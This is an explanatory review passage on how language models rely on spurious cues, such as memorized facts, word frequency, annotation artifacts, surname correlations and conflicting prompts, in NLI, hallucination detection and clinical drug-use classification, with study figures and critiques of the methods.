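Neither preference training nor supervised fine-tuning is clearly more robust to spurious cues. Preference methods, including DPO and KTO (which learns from single answers marked good or bad, not from pairs), can be relatively robust in mathematical reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, tends to be more robust in complex, context-heavy tasks. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) disputes the common view that supervised fine-tuning generalizes worse than reinforcement learning, and reports strong results for supervised fine-tuning under the right conditions.

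The content of the supervised examples can greatly affect how well a model generalizes. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on logic puzzles whose statements agreed with common sense. After training on 100 examples to give only the answer, the model scored 99.75% on new puzzles of that kind but 61.5% on puzzles that went against common sense. Training on 90% of the dataset raised the first score to 100% and lowered the second to 58%. When the model wrote out its reasoning, the second score rose to 74%. When random letters replaced the things named in the puzzles, in both training and testing, the model scored 91.5% on the puzzles that had originally gone against common sense, even when it gave only the answer.

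## Cues from pretraining: remembered facts and word frequency

Pretraining text also contains regularities, which can affect tasks for which a model has seen no labelled examples. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) identified two that distort NLI answers. One depends on remembered facts. The word-overlap tests given to BERT could not have revealed it, because HANS sentences describe unnamed lawyers and actors, and a model has no facts about them to remember.

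Attestation bias is a model's tendency to answer "entailed" because it has memorized the hypothesis as true, regardless of the premise. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and a model that relies only on having memorized the hypothesis gets this right. "Google owns YouTube" does not entail "Google bought YouTube", because a company can own something without having bought it. But the same model wrongly answers "entailed" here too, because "Google bought YouTube" is also a well-known fact.

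Relative frequency bias is the tendency to answer "entailed" when the premise uses a rarer expression than the hypothesis. For example, "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol", and "contains" is more common than "consists chiefly of". The bias often gives the right answer because general words tend to be more common than specific ones.

### Swapping the premise

McKenna and colleagues used 1,784 sentence pairs from the Levy/Holt dataset, choosing pairs where entailment holds in only one direction. Both sentences in a pair mention the same two things, and the premise entails the hypothesis in half of the pairs. They tested the base models LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B, and text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.5. Each prompt included four worked examples because the two base models were close to chance without them.

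The main test of attestation bias had three steps.

1. The researchers showed the model the hypothesis alone and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. They counted it as attested if the model answered "true".
2. They replaced the premise's verb phrase with a random one that fitted the same kinds of things. For the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas", the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas".
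3. They asked whether the new premise entailed the hypothesis. The right answer was now nearly always no.

LLaMA wrongly answered "entailed" 1.9 times as often when the hypothesis was attested as when it was not. The ratio was 2.0 for PaLM and 2.2 for GPT-3.5, which made this error on 41.3% of attested hypotheses and 18.8% of the others. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true barely lowered these rates, to 39.0% and 17.6%.

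Some random premises entail the hypothesis by accident. McKenna and colleagues checked the new pairs by hand and put the share at 9.6%. GPT-3.5's other scores imply that about 74% of the hypotheses were attested. Even if every accidental entailment fell in that group, they would make up 13% of it. Without them, the error rate for attested hypotheses would still be about 33%, compared with 18.8%.

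### Replacing the names

A second experiment kept the verb phrases but changed the names, which doesn't affect the correct label. In one version, "India exports tons of rice" became "location X exports tons of food Y". Other versions used random real names that were either rare or common in news text. The table shows recall, the share of entailed pairs that the model recognized.

| Names | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
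|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 |
| Generic ("location X") | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
| Random, rare | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| Random, common | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

McKenna and colleagues conclude that names act as an index to memorized statements. But recall alone overstates how much accuracy GPT-3.5 lost when common names replaced the original ones. Its precision (the share of its "entailed" answers that were right) rose from 62.4% to 68.8%. These figures imply that it wrongly accepted about 56% of the non-entailed pairs with the original names and 25% with common ones, so its overall accuracy fell only from about 68% to 65%. The original names mostly made it more likely to answer "entailed". PaLM's accuracy fell more, from about 74% to 65%.

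Common names lowered recall more than rare ones in all three models. The paper infers that the more a model's training data covers something, the worse the model is at drawing new inferences about it. Another possible explanation is that the model rejects the new statement as false. In one altered pair, the conclusion is that Helsinki exports Granny Smith apples. A model trained on text about Helsinki may reject this because it relies on remembered facts, as it does when it accepts a familiar statement.

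### Testing word frequency

To test the frequency bias, the researchers used Google's counts of words in books to estimate how common each verb phrase was, and dropped the third of pairs in which the two frequencies were closest. They again used random premises, and replaced the names with generic labels to keep the models from relying on remembered facts. LLaMA wrongly answered "entailed" 1.6 times as often when the premise had the rarer phrase as when it had the more common one. The ratio was 1.8 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM. The effect was weaker with the original names.

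*LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* explains why this cue is useful. In WordNet, a dictionary that links specific terms to general ones, the general terms were about three times as frequent on average. For example, "whisper" is rarer than "talk", and whispering to someone entails talking to them. Because the cue comes partly from language itself, changing how people write NLI datasets would not remove it completely.

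### How much of the score depends on memory?

McKenna and colleagues then split the original pairs by whether relying on memory of the hypothesis would give the model the right label. The scores below summarize precision and recall on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Model | Memory right | Memory wrong | Memory right, names hidden | Memory wrong, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
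| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

The gaps with the original names are 57, 74 and 48 points. The corresponding gaps for word frequency are only about 10 points each, but LLaMA's gap doubles when the names are hidden.

Memory of particular facts can't explain all of the larger gaps. With generic labels in place of names, GPT-3.5 judged only two hypotheses to be true, yet its gap was still 48 points. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports an even clearer case, in which Llama 3 70B Instruct, prompted without examples, scored 81.1 where memory was right and 0.0 where it was wrong. When the researchers replaced the names with types such as "medicine", the scores were 70.3 and 2.4. These gaps may remain because a hypothesis can sound plausible from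 its verb phrase alone, or because the pairs where memory was wrong are harder. The random-premise test is better evidence of attestation bias because it changes the premise and keeps the hypothesis fixed.

Liu and colleagues also developed a method that uses the bias. They had the model find other names that made the premise true, then asked it about the hypothesis with those names and averaged the answers. If the premise is true, a hypothesis that follows from it must also be true, so remembered facts become relevant evidence. Llama 3's overall score rose from 36.7 to 50.9 and its gap fell from 81 to 46 points, but the method made the frequency bias worse.

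### Does the reliance shrink in larger or newer models?

The three original models do not show a simple size effect. PaLM, the largest, had about the same error ratio as LLaMA in the random-premise test. On RTE-1, a set of more varied sentences, PaLM's gap between the two memory groups was 3.7 points, compared with 24.7 for LLaMA and 37.1 for GPT-3.5. The models also differ in pretraining and tuning. Two base models show the bias, so instruction tuning is not necessary for it.

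GPT-4 had the same weakness in a smaller test. Its F1 score was 85.1 where the other three models' majority answer about the hypothesis matched the label and 67.6 where it did not. Random answering could score at most 70.3 and 62.0, respectively, so GPT-4's advantage over guessing fell from 14.8 points to 5.6.

*LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* compares model sizes more closely for word frequency. It tested models before and after fine-tuning on a dataset of entailments between verb phrases. Each cell gives the score on examples where frequency points to the right label, then the score on examples where it points to the wrong one.

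| Model | Before fine-tuning | Gap | After fine-tuning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 / 57.2 | 8.1 | 83.6 / 58.8 | 24.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 / 61.7 | 12.3 | 85.2 / 62.5 | 22.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 / 70.6 | 13.7 | 85.3 / 69.7 | 15.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the 70B model did better than the 8B model on both groups, but the gap between its scores on the two groups was no smaller. Fine-tuning widened the gaps by raising scores where the cue helped, while scores hardly changed where it misled. The paper describes this as increased reliance on the cue, but it could equally be described as improvement only on the pairs where frequency and entailment agree.

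Some newer models are almost unaffected by a related cue, whether a conclusion fits common belief. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* compared accuracy on syllogisms where logic and common belief agree with accuracy where they conflict. The difference was 1.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.8 for GPT-OSS-20B, but 31.6 for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and 12.9 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Model size is a poor predictor of the difference, and so is a reasoning label, since Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking had a difference of 28.0 points.

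### Cues from how people wrote the hypotheses

Trained NLI models can also answer without using the premise, for a different reason. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier using only the hypotheses. Its accuracy was 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI, compared with 34.3% and 35% for always choosing the most common label. It beat this baseline on six of the ten datasets they tested.

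In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues traced the cue to the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. To contradict a premise, workers often added a negation or wrote that someone was sleeping. To write an entailed sentence, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example for a premise about two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors". Both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment in SNLI.

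A word cue such as "outdoors" depends on the dataset. A classifier has to learn from labelled pairs that the word goes with entailment, and the link may not hold in data that other people write under different instructions. Attestation bias needs no NLI training and depends on whether the model labels the statement true. The two can overlap. A science dataset in the Poliak study contains the hypothesis "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", which a model could accept either from its wording or from remembered facts about biology. McKenna and colleagues suggest that memory may have contributed to the earlier classifiers' scores, but they did not test this.

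The wording cue remains when language models write the data. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B wrote new hypotheses for part of SNLI. BERT classifiers given only these hypotheses were 86% to 96% accurate.

### Surnames and confident false answers

A model can also use a pretraining cue to fill in a fact it never learned. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, planted such a cue in the biographies of 20,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, including a birth city, a university and an employer. With probability ρ, the surname determined the attribute. Otherwise the researchers chose it at random from K possible values. The surname's usual answer is therefore right with probability

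ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

At ρ = 0 the surname does not help predict the answer, and at ρ = 0.9 it predicts the right answer at least 90% of the time.

The researchers trained GPT-2-style models on 10,000 of the people, then asked about people who did not exist. Common methods for detecting invented answers, such as measuring the model's uncertainty or training a probe on its activations, worked much worse as ρ rose. The same happened when they added the biographies to SmolLM2, a pretrained model with 1.7 billion parameters.

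They also trained models to answer "I don't know" when asked about unfamiliar people. With a stronger surname cue, the models refused less often on unfamiliar people and were less accurate on familiar ones. Almost all of the lost accuracy came from unnecessary refusals rather than false answers. The cue apparently made it harder for the models to distinguish familiar people from unfamiliar ones.

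If a surname gives the right city 90% of the time, a model's high confidence in that city is justified, even for a person who was not in its training data. But its confidence is then about as high for a guess as for a remembered fact. In the paper's theoretical model, where the cue predicts one of two labels correctly 99% of the time, the output for an unseen case approaches 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so a confidence threshold below that would not filter out the guess.

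Wang and colleagues describe these errors as immune to model scaling. Their evidence is a comparison of refusal-trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, in which the larger ones did no better. Even the largest is small by current standards, so the comparison cannot show whether scaling helps at the size of Llama 3 70B or GPT-5.

The tests on larger models show that confident errors still occur there, but not whether they become rarer with size. The researchers gave GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models short factual questions. As a stand-in for ρ, they measured how often things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles:

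overlap = articles mentioning both ÷ articles mentioning either

When overlap was higher, the models gave more consistent answers and reported more confidence, and detection methods worked less well for the two open models. Asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, one model answered the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. "Computer scientist" has an overlap of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one. The example fits the explanation well, but the overall result is a correlation, and questions with high overlap may differ from the others in many ways.

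### When the prompt contradicts memory

Using remembered facts is a mistake when the task is to judge what follows from a premise, but it can be right when the prompt contains a falsehood. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, tested prompts containing falsehoods on three base models and their instruction-tuned versions. In the short condition, the prompt stated a false fact in one sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", then repeated the start of the sentence for the model to complete. In the other condition, a coherent passage supported the same falsehood with invented details, such as Messi's selection by an NBA team. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

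| Model | Short, base | Short, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Instruction tuning cut the rate by 41 to 50 points for the short statement and by at most 12 for the passage. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models less likely to follow bare contradictions but leaves them vulnerable to well-written misinformation.

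The short prompt may partly measure copying. Repeating a sentence that has just appeared is the most obvious continuation, so a base model's false answer does not necessarily show that the prompt overrode a remembered fact. Besides being more persuasive than the short statements, the passages repeat the false answer three to five times and end with a question, so the study does not isolate the effect of the invented evidence. The study mostly tested facts about athletes and their sports, and it did not use the chat format in which people normally use tuned models.

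Earlier results are consistent with this, however. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts two studies. In a 2021 study that only swapped a name in a passage, models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time. In a 2024 study that used fluent false evidence, they followed the text 96% of the time. The paper also cites a test in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it could answer from memory fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a highly plausible conflicting claim. The strength of the memory also matters. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) found that models held on to well-known facts, such as world capitals, more firmly than to Olympic winners, and that larger models stayed closer to what they had learned.

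How much a model relies on memory therefore depends on how well it has learned the fact and how the prompt presents the alternative, not just on the model's size or tuning. A tuned model that gives little weight to a short false statement might do the same with a correct one-line update or the short premise of an NLI question, though Pandere and colleagues tested neither.

Tuning mostly changed the strength of the models' existing parts. The attention heads that most affected whether a model followed the prompt or its memory were largely the same before and after tuning. Suppressing five heads that push the model towards the prompt reduced how often base models followed it by 31 to 83 percentage points, while suppressing random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

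### Drug use in clinical notes

In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied a plausible association that could harm patients. Models classified patients' drug use as current, past, or none/unknown from the social history section of hospital notes. The researchers measured how often a model reported drug use when the notes recorded none, and whether this happened more when the patient drank or smoked.

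These are the false positive rates for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Prompt | Patient drinks or used to | No recorded alcohol use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 66.2% | 28.8% | 37.4 |
| Three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 36.6 |
| Up to eight examples | 45.5% | 10.8% | 34.7 |
| Warning against assumptions | 40.7% | 5.4% | 35.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 33.8% | 6.8% | 27.0 |

Every remedy reduced the errors, and step-by-step reasoning halved them for patients with a history of drinking. But most of the remedies lowered the error rates for both groups of patients by similar amounts, leaving the gap almost unchanged, because the model reported drug use less often in general. Fine-tuning the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on notes from the same source did more to narrow the gap, from 35.7 points to 20.3. Medical training alone did not prevent the gap, which was 50.7 points with three examples and 41.5 with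 reasoning in Llama3-Med42-70B, a version of Llama 3 adapted for medicine.

The researchers deleted the mentions of alcohol to test whether they caused the errors. Llama 3.1 70B's false positive rate fell from 66.2% to 55.2% for patients who drank and from 28.8% to 25.2% for the others. The mentions had an effect, but a gap of about 30 points remained without them. It may come from references to smoking, which were still in the notes, or from other differences in notes about patients who drink.

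The model also made these errors more often for men who drank (71.2%) than for women who drank (53.7%), although the percentages imply that only 41 women drank.

Sakib and colleagues think the bias probably comes from pretraining text that links different kinds of substance use. The errors were most frequent when the prompt contained no examples, so the examples did not create them. The study did not compare base and tuned versions of the same model, so later training may also have contributed.
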